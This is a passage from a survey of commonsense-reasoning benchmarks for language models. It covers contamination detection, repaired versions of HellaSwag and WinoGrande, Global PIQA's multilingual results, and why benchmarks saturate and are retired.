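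Detection is harder still for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on such models and found that a model's scores could be substantially inflated while most of the detectors did little better than guessing. The experiments used mathematics and science questions, so the paper has no figures for PIQA or similar benchmarks.

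### Positive and negative results for a PIQA score

A significant result from an ordering test on a properly shuffled PIQA file, or a match with planted markers if a future version had them, would justify concluding that the model trained on that file. It would not show how many points the model gained. The choice of file also matters because the development file includes the answers, unlike the public test file.

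A high Min-K% Prob score supports only the conclusion that the wording is familiar to the model. On PIQA, the model may have trained on the how-to page behind an item but not on the item itself. Exact completion of an item's hidden text is stronger evidence of contamination if that text is long and hard to guess. To estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, a tester needs new items that people find as hard as the originals.

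If an ordering test is negative, the training data probably does not contain many exact copies of the test file in its original order. Based on leaks they planted, Oren and colleagues infer that the models they audited had probably not seen most of the test sets more than two to ten times. The training data could still contain a single copy, scattered items, paraphrases or source pages. Negative results from tests based on recall or token probabilities rule out less, because those tests often miss leaks that researchers have planted.

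The PIQA results above all come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are not evidence for or against the 96.0% that Baidu reported in 2026. Baidu released its model openly, so an outsider could run the ordering test on the 1,838 development items, after checking that their order is arbitrary. A tiny p-value would be good evidence that the model had trained on the questions used to score it. A large p-value would make it unlikely that repeated copies of the file explain the 96.0%, but the model could still have learned some of the answers from scattered copies.

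## English successors: corrected, reworded and new items

Researchers can try to improve tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande by deleting faulty items, rewording sound ones or writing new ones. Each change rules out only some explanations for a high score. Scores often fall afterwards, but that doesn't always mean the test separates the best models again.

### One item in four forms

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a HellaSwag item about a woman and a barbell. The first three rows below condense the paper's versions, and the last is invented.

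| Form | What the model reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A lady goes up to a barbell, bends down and takes hold of it. | She stands and lifts it over her head. |
| Reworded | A woman approaches a weightlifting bar, crouches and grips the metal rod. | She rises and hoists it above her head. |
| Altered | The lady takes hold of the barbell, then realizes she has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout. | None of the four endings fits. |
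| New | A barbell has heavy plates on its left end and none on its right. Someone lifts it by the middle. | The left end drops. |

Rewording reduces the advantage of a model that remembers the exact text. But the wrong endings stay the same, so a model can still reject the one in which the lady "swings and lands in her arms" without reading the scene.

In the altered version, the original correct ending is still listed but is now wrong. This exposes a model that has memorized the answer, as well as one that picks that ending only because it is the most fluent. It also adds a new difficulty, because the model must reject all four endings.

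Nobody can have trained on the new item before its publication. As with any fresh item, though, its difficulty may not match the original's.

### GoldenSwag and the deletion of faulty items

The first version of the HellaSwag study by Chizhov and colleagues proposed a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. It has 1,525 items, 15% of HellaSwag's development set. The researchers, who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the text, removed an item if:

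- the scene or the correct ending was ungrammatical or nonsensical, or a wrong ending was ungrammatical;
- Claude disagreed with the label, found another ending equally good, found all four implausible or refused to judge the item on ethical grounds;
- the longest and shortest endings differed in length by more than 30%, or by more than 15% if the correct one was longest;
- at least seven of ten models had picked the right ending without seeing the scene.

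These rules allow nonsensical wrong endings, and many probably remain in GoldenSwag. Claude rated only 4.9% of HellaSwag's items, about 490, as high quality in grammar and sense. Even if GoldenSwag included all of them, at least two-thirds of its items would fall short of that rating.

The filters also removed nearly all the video captions. Claude found language errors in the scenes of 95.7% of the caption items, compared with 12.9% of the how-to items. At most about 140 captions could pass the filter for language errors, so how-to text makes up at least 91% of GoldenSwag, up from 68% of HellaSwag. Caption scenes usually stop partway through a sentence by design, and Claude may have counted some of these breaks as errors.

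The smaller models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the larger ones scored higher. A good filter should have this effect, since giveaways raise weak models' scores and bad labels lower strong models' scores. The filtering widens the gap between weak and strong models, but it also moves the strong ones closer to the maximum score. GoldenSwag is also noisier because it is smaller. Two models near 95% need to differ by about 1.1 points to be told apart on GoldenSwag, compared with 0.4 points on the full development set.

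Without the scene, the smaller models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence that the shortcuts are gone, because the same ten models were used to select the items. A filter that discards items most of these models guess correctly leaves items they tend to guess wrong, much as adversarial filtering does. Testing a model not used in the filtering would be a fairer check.

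The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether GoldenSwag separates the best models.

### WinoWhat and the reworded WinoGrande

*WinoWhat* rewrites WinoGrande's 1,267 development sentences so that the blank comes last. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each proposed a version of every sentence. The researchers chose the best version of each and corrected 433 by hand. They dropped 82 items whose originals had faults such as grammatical errors, and left another 22 doubtful items out of the experiments.

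Three of the researchers then rated 100 of the new sentences for grammar and the position of the blank. All three accepted 85, and at least two accepted 97. They did not check whether people could still find the answer.

The researchers tested 18 open models from five families (Llama 1, Llama 2, Gemma 2, OPT and Pythia). Every model scored lower on the reworded sentences, by 9 points on average and 12 at most. The table shows the best model in each family, along with two smaller comparisons to check for memorization. One uses 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose labels are private, and the other uses 100 items from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, which has been on the web since 2012. Each cell gives the score before and after rewording.

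| Model | WinoGrande development | WinoGrande test sample | Winograd sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Llama 1 65B | 77% → 67% | 79% → 69% | 91% → 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

Gemma 2 27B's score of 66% on the original development items looks wrong. It is lower than the 9B model's score and nearly 18 points below the 83.7% that Google reported. Something in the setup evidently didn't suit the 27B model.

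### Why memorization doesn't explain the drop

The training data of Llama 1 and Pythia is public, so the researchers could search it for complete WinoGrande items. They found none in Pythia's data and 22 in Llama 1's, each appearing once, in academic papers that quoted the benchmark. The four Llama 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22 items than on the rest (p-values ranged from 0.054 to 0.267).

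With only 22 items, that comparison could miss a large effect. But even if Llama 1 7B had memorized all 22 answers, its total score would have risen by only about half a point, whereas it fell by 12 points after rewording. Pythia 12B lost 11 points without having seen a single complete item. The search would have missed reworded copies, but those would also have helped with the reworded test.

The sample with private labels supports the same conclusion, since most models lost a similar amount there even though they had no public answer key to memorize. Memorization may matter more for the older Winograd items. More than half of them appear in Llama 1's training data, and Llama 1 65B lost 23 points on them. Each sample has only 100 items, so differences of a few points between the columns are not meaningful.

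The change in scoring is a more likely cause. An invented sentence in the WinoGrande format is "The blanket covered the whole sofa because the _ was wide." In the original format, the evaluator fills in each noun and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "was wide" after it. The scored words are the same both times, so neither noun gains from being common. A reworded version might be "The blanket covered the whole sofa because of the width of the _." Now the evaluator compares the probabilities of "blanket" and "sofa" themselves, which favors the more common noun. It also favors a noun that is a single token, because the method adds up log-probabilities without adjusting for length.

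*WinoWhat* acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of new wording from that of new scoring. It proposes a third version of the sentences, reworded but with the blank allowed to stay in the middle, so that the original scoring still works. Moving the blank to the end also made some sentences stilted. The researchers argue that a robust model should cope with these, but even if it should, part of the drop reflects unusual syntax rather than a lack of common sense.

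WinoWhat's reworded sentences leave more room above the top score than the originals, but they spread the models out less. The 18 models tested scored from 54% to 78% on the original sentences and from 52% to 70% on the reworded ones. The four Pythia models fell from between 54% and 63% to 52% or 53%, which is close to chance. The tests did not include the best models of 2025 and 2026.

### HellaSwag-Pro and altered questions

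HellaSwag-Pro has seven variants of each of 1,600 questions in English and Chinese. One variant only rewords the question. The others either ask for the scene that led to an ending, the reason for an action or the order of events, or change the scene so that a different answer becomes correct. Alibaba's Qwen-Max drafted 24,260 variants, and human checkers kept 11,200.

These are the English scores for people and the four commercial models:

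| | Original questions | Average over variants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 87.6% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1% | 66.0% |

The variants separated the leading models of the time. The gap between the best and worst of the four grew from 3.5 points to 9.5, and Claude moved from last place to second. People found the variants no harder than the originals, which *WinoWhat* could not show for its sentences. All four models date from 2024, so the table doesn't show whether the variants would separate today's best models.

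Plain rewording was among the easiest variants, which is further evidence that models don't depend mainly on remembering the exact text. Negation was by far the hardest, with an average accuracy of 9%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that models have learned biases from their training text. The barbell item suggests a simpler explanation. Its negated version ends with "The lady will not", and the answer labeled correct begins with "swings", while two of the wrong answers begin with "bend" and "adjust". Only those two are grammatical, so a fluent model should choose one of them under cloze scoring, which the researchers used for the open models. A single example can't show how common the fault is, but a score so far below chance suggests a systematic cause.

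The open models' scores depended heavily on the testing method. The English-language ones averaged 40.7% on the English variants under cloze scoring, but 60.4% when they were given three worked examples and asked to reason in writing before answering. The same difference in method makes comparisons between the open models and the commercial ones unreliable.

### Whether the repaired tests rank models differently

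Repairing a benchmark might lower every model's score without changing how the models rank. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four original benchmarks and a revised version of each. The revised versions were GoldenSwag, WinoWhat, a reworded PIQA with about 1,800 items, and a filtered Social IQa with about 1,300.

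Three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had. The fourth, WinoWhat, produced a ranking less similar to WinoGrande's and to those of the other commonsense tests.

To test whether the revised benchmarks rank models more accurately, Gevers and Daelemans compared the rankings with results on eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge. None of the revisions reliably predicted these results better than its original. On one task, about characters who hold false beliefs, WinoWhat's ranking had a correlation of only 0.35 with the models' results, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande. This fits the suspicion that WinoWhat partly measures how models handle its sentence structure and scoring.

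The originals were not especially good predictors either. They best predicted scores on the false-belief task and on TRIP, in which a model follows physical changes through a short story. Across all comparisons, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by an average of six places. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, no correlation remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, though, this analysis can detect only strong effects. Some tasks are also very small. One has 31 items, so a model's score on it can easily be off by nine points.

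The agreement between original and revised rankings is weak evidence about the strongest models. When the models range from 1 to 72 billion parameters, most of the correlation comes from large models outscoring small ones, so a revision could reorder the top three and barely change it. To find out whether a revision helps distinguish the strongest models, researchers would have to run several frontier models on both versions and compare each pair of models item by item.

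### BrainBench and its trick questions

New tests can target the mistakes that strong models still make. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a tempting wrong answer. One question is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The short distance suggests walking, but returning the car requires driving it there.

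Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026, without examples or instructions to reason. Each model answered every question several times, and another language model marked the answers. (The paper gives the number of runs as ten but the number of responses per model as 300, which would mean three. The published percentages also fit three.) Four of the models show the range:

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in every run |
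|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

BrainBench clearly separates the two generations of OpenAI models, but its 100 questions are too few to separate the leading models. Two models near 80% need to differ by about eight points to be clearly distinguished. The six newer models all scored between 70.7% and 80.3%, so only the highest and lowest are clearly different. Claude Haiku 4.5 has higher average accuracy than GPT-5.4 but answers a smaller share of questions correctly every time.

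Some of the unsolved questions may be flawed. For three of them, no model ever gave the correct answer. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but their answer keys could also be wrong, and there is no formal human score to check against. In one published example, which is open to dispute, the user's internet connection is down and the question is whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The keyed answer is to call, because googling needs the internet, but many people would search using their phone's mobile connection.

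Tang found the categories partly by studying the known failures of earlier models, so the difficulty may not last. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o. The scores are from March 2026 and don't cover models released since then.

### GIM and the cost of harder items

Meta's *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with longer problems and far more work on each. Its 820 problems rely on widely accessible knowledge but require the solver to combine several kinds of reasoning. In one, a historian asks about a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, and ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the letter is probably not genuine.

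Meta kept all 820 problems private until it had tested the models on its leaderboard, then released 615 of the problems. If a future model does much better on the public problems than on the 205 that remain private, contamination is a likely reason.

Patel and colleagues estimate each model's ability in logits, using a version of the two-parameter curve from item response theory. The 22 models, many run at several reasoning settings, span about three logits. A gain of one logit raises the expected score on a typical problem from 50% to about 73%. Patel and colleagues give most results a margin of about 0.05 logits either way and advise readers to ignore differences smaller than about 0.1.

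Those margins are probably too narrow. Five language models graded each answer, and the standard error formula treats their grades as independent. The graders agree closely, so five grades contain little more information than one. If the graders agreed perfectly, the true margin would be √5 times as large, or about 0.11 logits. The test would still distinguish many levels of ability across three logits, although the models at the bottom mostly ran without a reasoning step.

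GIM is a much broader test than PIQA and includes knowledge that isn't common sense as PIQA uses the term, such as when ZIP codes began. The human comparison group could use the internet and language models, so its scores don't measure what people can do unaided. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours of expert work. At that rate, a set as large as PIQA's 1,838 development items would take about 20,000 hours.

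## Successors in other languages: Global PIQA

Harder English items take a lot of work to write. Researchers can also make a test harder by asking about everyday life in other languages, which models have been trained on less. The easiest way is to translate an English test, but the translation keeps some of the original's faults.

### What a translated test keeps from English

Everyday questions written in English assume the objects and habits of English-speaking countries. For example, a hypothetical item might ask how to unclog a garbage disposal, the grinder under many American kitchen sinks. Even a flawless Yoruba translation would still test knowledge of American kitchens, so a model could answer many such items correctly without knowing how people in Lagos cook or store food.

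*XCOPA* (2020), an early and careful translated test, extends COPA to other languages. In COPA, an older English test, the model reads a sentence and picks the more likely of two causes or results. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) reports that XCOPA has 100 validation items and 500 test items in each language. The items match across 11 languages, so researchers can compare a model's Swahili score with its Thai score.

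The multilingual models of 2020 scored lower on XCOPA in its own languages than English models did on the same test translated into English. This suggests that the items required little local knowledge, because translation wouldn't give an English model knowledge of a Quechua custom. XCOPA probably measured reading ability in each language as much as common sense. Scores soon rose, and in 2022 Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat RoBERTa's result by 14 points with only four worked examples.

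A translated test may also inherit contamination, because a model that has memorized an English item might recognize it in Italian. How often this happens is unclear, since even the evidence on reworded English items is mixed. Translated tests can also end up in training data themselves: *MEGAVERSE*'s ordering test flagged XCOPA for three instruction-tuned models.

### How speakers built Global PIQA

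Global PIQA uses PIQA's format, but speakers of each language write their own items. Its organisers announced the project in June 2025 and asked for at least 100 items per language by mid-September. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries took part.

The first version of Global PIQA, from October 2025, covered 116 language varieties. A variety is a language in a particular dialect or script, so Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters count separately. The 2026 revision covers 141 varieties, corrects many items, tests newer models and adds a translated set of questions. It also leaves out data from contributors at institutions under US sanctions, because publication rules would otherwise have prevented peer review.

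| | Non-parallel split | Parallel split |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the items | Written separately for each language | Written in English, then translated |
| Varieties | 136 | 131 |
| Items per variety | 100 | 103 |
| Options | 2 | 4 |
| Chance | 50% | 25% |

In the non-parallel split, Finnish contributors wrote about saunas and log cabins, and a French contributor wrote about taking the Paris metro. The organisers class 59.9% of the items as culturally specific. One organiser, a native English speaker, read the items in English translation and marked an item as culturally specific if, for example, it described a local tradition, named a dish with no good English equivalent or had an answer that varies by region.

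That figure overstates how much local knowledge the test requires. The organisers acknowledge that a model can often work out the answer to a marked item from the rest of the sentence. The share of marked items ranges from 100% for Korean and Hindi to 13% for English and 3% for Canadian French.

The organisers selected the items in five steps:

1. They dropped about 2,000 of the 31,000 submitted items, including logic puzzles and trivial questions such as whether heated water becomes hot or cold.
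2. They removed items that repeated another item's prompt.
3. They removed items whose two solutions differed in length by more than about 25 characters.
4. They removed items that shared more than half of their distinctive words with another item.
5. They sampled 100 items per variety, taking culturally specific ones first and, among those, preferring items written without a language model's help.

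The length rule removes one of the clues in HellaSwag, but the organisers skipped any filter that would have left a language with fewer than 100 items. Hindi and Yoruba each had about 1,400 candidate items, but many other languages had barely 100, so the filters could remove few items from those languages and length clues are more likely to remain in them.

Speakers of 126 of the 136 varieties then reviewed the selected items. They edited 7.3% of them and replaced 22 Malayalam items that made no sense. Earlier spot checks had found two contributions in which the correct and incorrect labels were often swapped. Such errors are less likely to have been found in the ten varieties that had no second review.

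### How native the items are

Some items in the non-parallel split were first written in English. One Yoruba contributor translated and adapted items from PIQA, and 35 of the 101 items from a Japanese group were reworked PIQA translations. These items could inherit PIQA's contamination. A Norwegian group guarded against this by searching its items for close matches to PIQA.

One of the two Estonian groups used a mild form of adversarial filtering, dropping or editing any item that six language models all got right. The best accuracy listed for Estonian in 2026 is 99%, so the added difficulty did not last.

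Native speakers can write questions that would not work in translation. Contributors to Global PIQA wrote Hebrew items around particular Hebrew constructions and Bulgarian items that depend on word endings. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) presents a separate test based on Turkish grammar. In one sentence, the words for "who ran away from reporters" come before both a fashion model and her bodyguard, and could describe either. World knowledge makes the fashion model more likely. Across 40 sentences, native speakers' choices clearly followed such knowledge, but its effect on the choices of three language models was weak, inconsistent or reversed. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the best systems.

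Even native speakers disagree about everyday customs. *Common to Whom?* reports that people from five regions of India answered 515 questions about daily life, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of them. The label on a Hindi item written by one person may therefore be right in one region and wrong in another. The Global PIQA organisers acknowledge that their items reflect the people who wrote them and may not represent whole cultures.

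### How translation can break a question

For the parallel split, two native English speakers wrote 109 questions that avoid local foods and customs. They drew loosely on PIQA, HellaSwag and other tests, and on a few non-parallel items that strong models had got wrong. Google's Gemini models translated the questions, and speakers of each language corrected the translations. Gemini translated each question and each option separately, because it sometimes made wrong options correct when given them with the question.

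The parallel split uses complete questions instead of PIQA's unfinished sentences, because the phrase that completes an English sentence may belong in the middle of the sentence in another language.

Some questions don't work in another language even when translated correctly. One item depended on the difference between "melt" and "dissolve", for which some languages use the same word. If a question asked what happens to sugar in hot tea and offered both "it melts" and "it dissolves", the right answer and a wrong one would be identical in those languages, and the item would have to be changed or dropped. The organisers kept 103 of the 109 questions, or 101 in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria.

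### Scores by language

The organisers tested 146 models, including seven closed models, whose weights are not public. They left out Anthropic's Claude Opus because they expected testing it to cost $400, more than all seven closed models combined.

Some closed systems average above 90%. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B averages 82.4% on the parallel split, with 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African ones. The gaps between individual languages are wider. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best system overall, scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye.

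Gemini answered all 103 questions correctly in English, so it evidently had the knowledge they require. Its errors in other languages probably come from misreading the questions or from faulty translations. For Gemini, the parallel split therefore mainly tests language comprehension.

Comparing the two splits can show whether a model struggles with a language or with local knowledge. These are the best accuracies that the organisers list for four African languages:

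| Language | Parallel (4 options) | Non-parallel (2 options) |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |

In Lingala and Malagasy, the best system answers translated questions well but does much worse on locally written ones. It may lack local knowledge, or more of the local questions may have wrong labels.

Isoko shows the opposite pattern, and guessing explains only part of it. After correction for chance, the score is 47% on the parallel questions and 92% on the non-parallel ones. A system that does so poorly on plain questions in Isoko should not do well on the locally written ones unless they are much simpler or contain clues to the answer. Such clues are plausible, since Gemma 3 12B scored about 80% on the English items without seeing the questions. A test that shows only the answer options in Isoko would help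 settle this.

The non-parallel items also come with English translations, and people corrected 92.6% of them. When a model gets a Lingala item wrong, an evaluator could give it the English version. If it gets that right, the problem is probably the language. If it gets that wrong too, missing local knowledge or a faulty item is more likely.

### What averaging over languages repairs

With 100 items, a score of 90% has a standard error of three points and a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models scoring near 90% in one language must differ by about six points for the benchmark to distinguish them.

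Averaging over languages reduces this noise. The non-parallel split has 13,600 items. If they were independent, the standard error of a 90% average would be about 0.26 points, and a gap of half a point between two models would be detectable. The true standard error is somewhat larger because some varieties share items, for example when the same language appears in two scripts.

Averaging across languages reduces noise less on the parallel split, because each model's roughly 13,500 answers come from the same 103 questions. In the worst case, a model would get each question right in every language or wrong in every language, and the standard error of a 90% average would still be three percentage points. The actual error is lower because models miss a question in some languages and not others, but only more questions would remove the noise that comes from having so few.

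Averaging does not correct wrong labels or remove clues to the answer. It can also hide serious failures. If a system's scores fell by 34 points in each of four varieties, its average across all 136 would fall by only one point. The average also depends on which languages volunteers supplied. Serbian and its Torlak dialect make up four of the varieties, and every variety from North and South America is a form of English, French, Spanish, Portuguese or another language of European origin.

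### Is Global PIQA saturated?

The organisers regard Global PIQA as unsaturated, and the large gaps between languages seem to support them. But such gaps don't always separate the best models. Six of the seven closed systems score lowest on Ekpeye, at 18% to 33%. Random guessing on 101 four-option questions would usually score between 17% and 33%. Ekpeye accounts for the 68-point gap, but its scores don't show which of the six systems is best.

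The results from October 2025 are better evidence for the organisers' view. These are non-parallel scores for the leading model from each of three companies:

| Languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 95.6% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| East Asia | 91.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| South Asia | 90.0% | 88.2% | 83.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 80.2% | 74.7% | 70.4% |
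| All varieties | 91.7% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

The three models were nearly tied on Western European and East Asian languages, but almost ten points separated the best from the worst on African ones. Global PIQA was therefore not saturated in 2025, and most of the difference between models came from lower-resource languages, those with little text available for training. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is consistent with this. For the top five systems, which scored between 87.4% and 91.7%, the index is about 0.34, near the bottom of the "moderate" range.

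By 2026, models had less room to improve on Global PIQA. The best accuracies that the organisers list average about 97% across all varieties on the parallel split and 94% on the non-parallel one. These may all be Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, because the list gives that model's 32% for Ekpeye rather than Gemini 3 Flash's 33%. On the parallel split, the best accuracy is below 95% in only 14 varieties. Four Nigerian languages, Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, account for nearly half of all the points lost.

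The highest achievable accuracy on the non-parallel split is uncertain. Fifteen people who answered items in 12 language varieties averaged 95.1%, but the groups that arranged such checks may also have written better items. The organisers also later corrected some of the labels on which people disagreed. For Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, the best model accuracy is 59%, and without a human score it is unclear whether this reflects model errors or incorrect labels.

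The organisers reply that Global PIQA also separates open models from closed ones and tracks progress in low-resource languages. The first point is right, since Gemma 4 31B scores 82.4% on the parallel split, far below the best closed models. But PIQA also still separates weaker models, so this gap doesn't show that Global PIQA can rank the best ones.

The second point is right for large changes. In October 2025, the best score was below 80% in seven languages. The table compares those scores with the 2026 list.

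| Language | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urhobo | 64% | 89% |
| Chakavian (Croatia) | 74% | 86% |
| Ekpeye | 60% | 70% |
| Idoma | 71% | 75% |
| Lingala | 68% | 72% |
| Manipuri (Meitei script) | 63% | 64% |
| Burushaski | 66% | 59% |

Only the changes in Urhobo and Chakavian are clearly larger than the sampling error in comparing two 100-item scores. Corrected items, as well as better models, may have contributed to these changes.

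### Scores since the revision

The newest models the organisers tested are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several later Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. The results therefore can't show whether the best systems at the end of 2026 still score differently.

Developers have reported some scores themselves. In May 2026, the tracker LLM Stats listed 11 on its *Global PIQA* page, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 93.4%, Gemini 3 Flash at 92.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 89.8%. Even if Google tested both Gemini models in the same way, the 0.6-point gap between them is close to the smallest difference detectable from the average.

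Future scores will also be harder to interpret because the items and their labels are public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that the training data includes datasets that anyone can readily download. This is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro trained on Global PIQA, which had appeared only weeks earlier, but later models have had more time to train on it. If a model's scores rise in Urhobo or Lingala, testing it on new items by the same contributors would help show whether it has learned more of the language or just the published answers.

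## What predicts a benchmark's lifespan, and when to retire it

Some benchmarks stop distinguishing models much sooner than others. BERT came within two points of the human score on SWAG two months after the test appeared. On SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, models outscored people within 18 months, according to a figure that Esposito and Zhang cite. HellaSwag lasted almost four years. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to look for properties that might explain such differences. They counted 29 of them as saturated (an index of 0.7 or more).

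### What goes with saturation

Besides age and test size, the study compared these properties. A templated benchmark's questions are made by filling in a fixed pattern, such as "What is the capital of _?"

| Property | Groups | Saturation | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 56 public, 4 private | no meaningful difference | similar |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | higher for English-only | English-only 16 months older on average |
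| Answer format | 28 with set options, 31 open-ended | no meaningful difference | similar |
| Templates | 14 templated, 46 not | no significant difference (p = 0.10) | similar |
| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | higher with faults | faulty ones 21 months older on average |
| Authorship | crowd workers, experts, programs or language models | higher for crowd workers, lower for experts | crowdsourced ones older |

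Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend is not statistically significant. If the youngest and oldest groups had about 20 benchmarks each, the difference in their saturation rates would amount to two or three benchmarks, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

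Akhtar and colleagues still name age and test size as the most consistent predictors, because both remained associated with the index in a regression that included all the other properties. The regression explains 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks used to fit it. With so many properties and so few benchmarks, it might predict the index much less accurately for new ones.

The researchers attribute the age effect to exposure: developers keep optimising against a fixed target until their scores converge. A simpler explanation is that older tests were only hard enough to challenge weaker models. Both explanations predict more saturation with age, but exposure should also make a popular benchmark saturate sooner than a neglected one of the same age. There is little sign of that. After controlling for age, the saturation index had a correlation of only 0.22 with citations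 (p = 0.12) and 0.05 with how often developers' reports include a benchmark (p = 0.73).

Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. If those two models score 95% and 93%, the index is 0.96 on a test with 115 items, 0.86 with 1,838 and 0.54 with 29,408. The study's advice to write more items is sound because larger tests can detect smaller differences, but this follows from statistics and doesn't depend on the survey's findings.

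Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, but four private benchmarks are too few to settle the matter. Even if keeping test data private halved a benchmark's chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, making the private group look like the public one. The study's narrower advice not to rely on secrecy alone is reasonable, since benchmarks with easy questions can saturate without any leak.

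Age also confounds the results for language and authorship. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that multilingual benchmarks look more durable largely because they are newer. They report that expert-written benchmarks are less saturated even at comparable ages, and point to ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard, which had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. But the authorship groups differ significantly in age (p = 0.0017), and dividing 60 benchmarks by both age and author type leaves few in each group. Experts also tend to write about harder subjects, so a physicist might not write more durable PIQA items than a crowd worker would.

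The study records each benchmark at only one moment, so it doesn't measure lifespans. Measuring them would require knowing when each test stopped separating the best models. The sample may also leave out the benchmarks with the shortest lifespans, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and a test that saturated within months might never appear in that many.

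### Why saturated tests stay in use

Developers have good reasons to go on reporting old tests. One is continuity. Tencent's card for Hy4-flash-base, which LLM Reference retrieved in November 2026, includes PIQA, and a developer who drops the test loses a comparison with models going back to GPT-3. (The comparison is only as good as the match between scoring methods.)

PIQA is also easy to run. The two solutions to all 1,838 development items come to about 78,000 words, the length of a short novel, and a program scores the answers. Building a new test takes far more effort; each problem in GIM, for example, took about 11 hours of expert work.

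Esposito and Zhang argue that this cost will keep rising, because better language models need harder items and, in their economic model, each further step in difficulty costs more than the last. In the same model, too few people pay for replacements, because whoever builds a good benchmark captures only part of its value. Both results follow from assumptions about costs and benefits. The assumption that each step costs more is doubtful for common sense, where an item can be hard without needing a rare expert. Global PIQA's volunteers produced difficult items by writing about everyday life in languages that models handle badly.

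Old tests also still work on small models, which score well below the ceiling.

### How Hugging Face replaced its tests

The Open LLM Leaderboard is the best-documented case of an organisation dropping these benchmarks. Hugging Face created it in 2023, after its own researchers had struggled to reproduce published scores, and ran every model on the same questions with the same software. HellaSwag was one of the four original tests, and Hugging Face added WinoGrande in November 2023. By June 2024 the leaderboard had scored about 7,400 models, and Hugging Face replaced the whole set. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons:

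- Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC.
- Some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Both had ended up in instruction data.
- Some tests had faults. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K setup ended a model's reply at the first colon, which penalised wordy models.

The announcement doesn't single out WinoGrande, which went with the rest.

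The new tests were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (expert knowledge), MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries), the hardest problems from MATH, IFEval (following precise instructions) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied tasks). BIG-Bench Hard needs some world knowledge, but none of the six is a dedicated commonsense test. Hugging Face stopped measuring common sense separately instead of looking for a harder test of it.

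It also rescaled the scores to correct for chance, which can reverse a ranking. In its example, model A scores 0% on an open-ended test and 52% on a two-option test, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Rescaling counts scores below chance as 0, so A's scores become 0 and 4, and B's become 10 and 0. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2.

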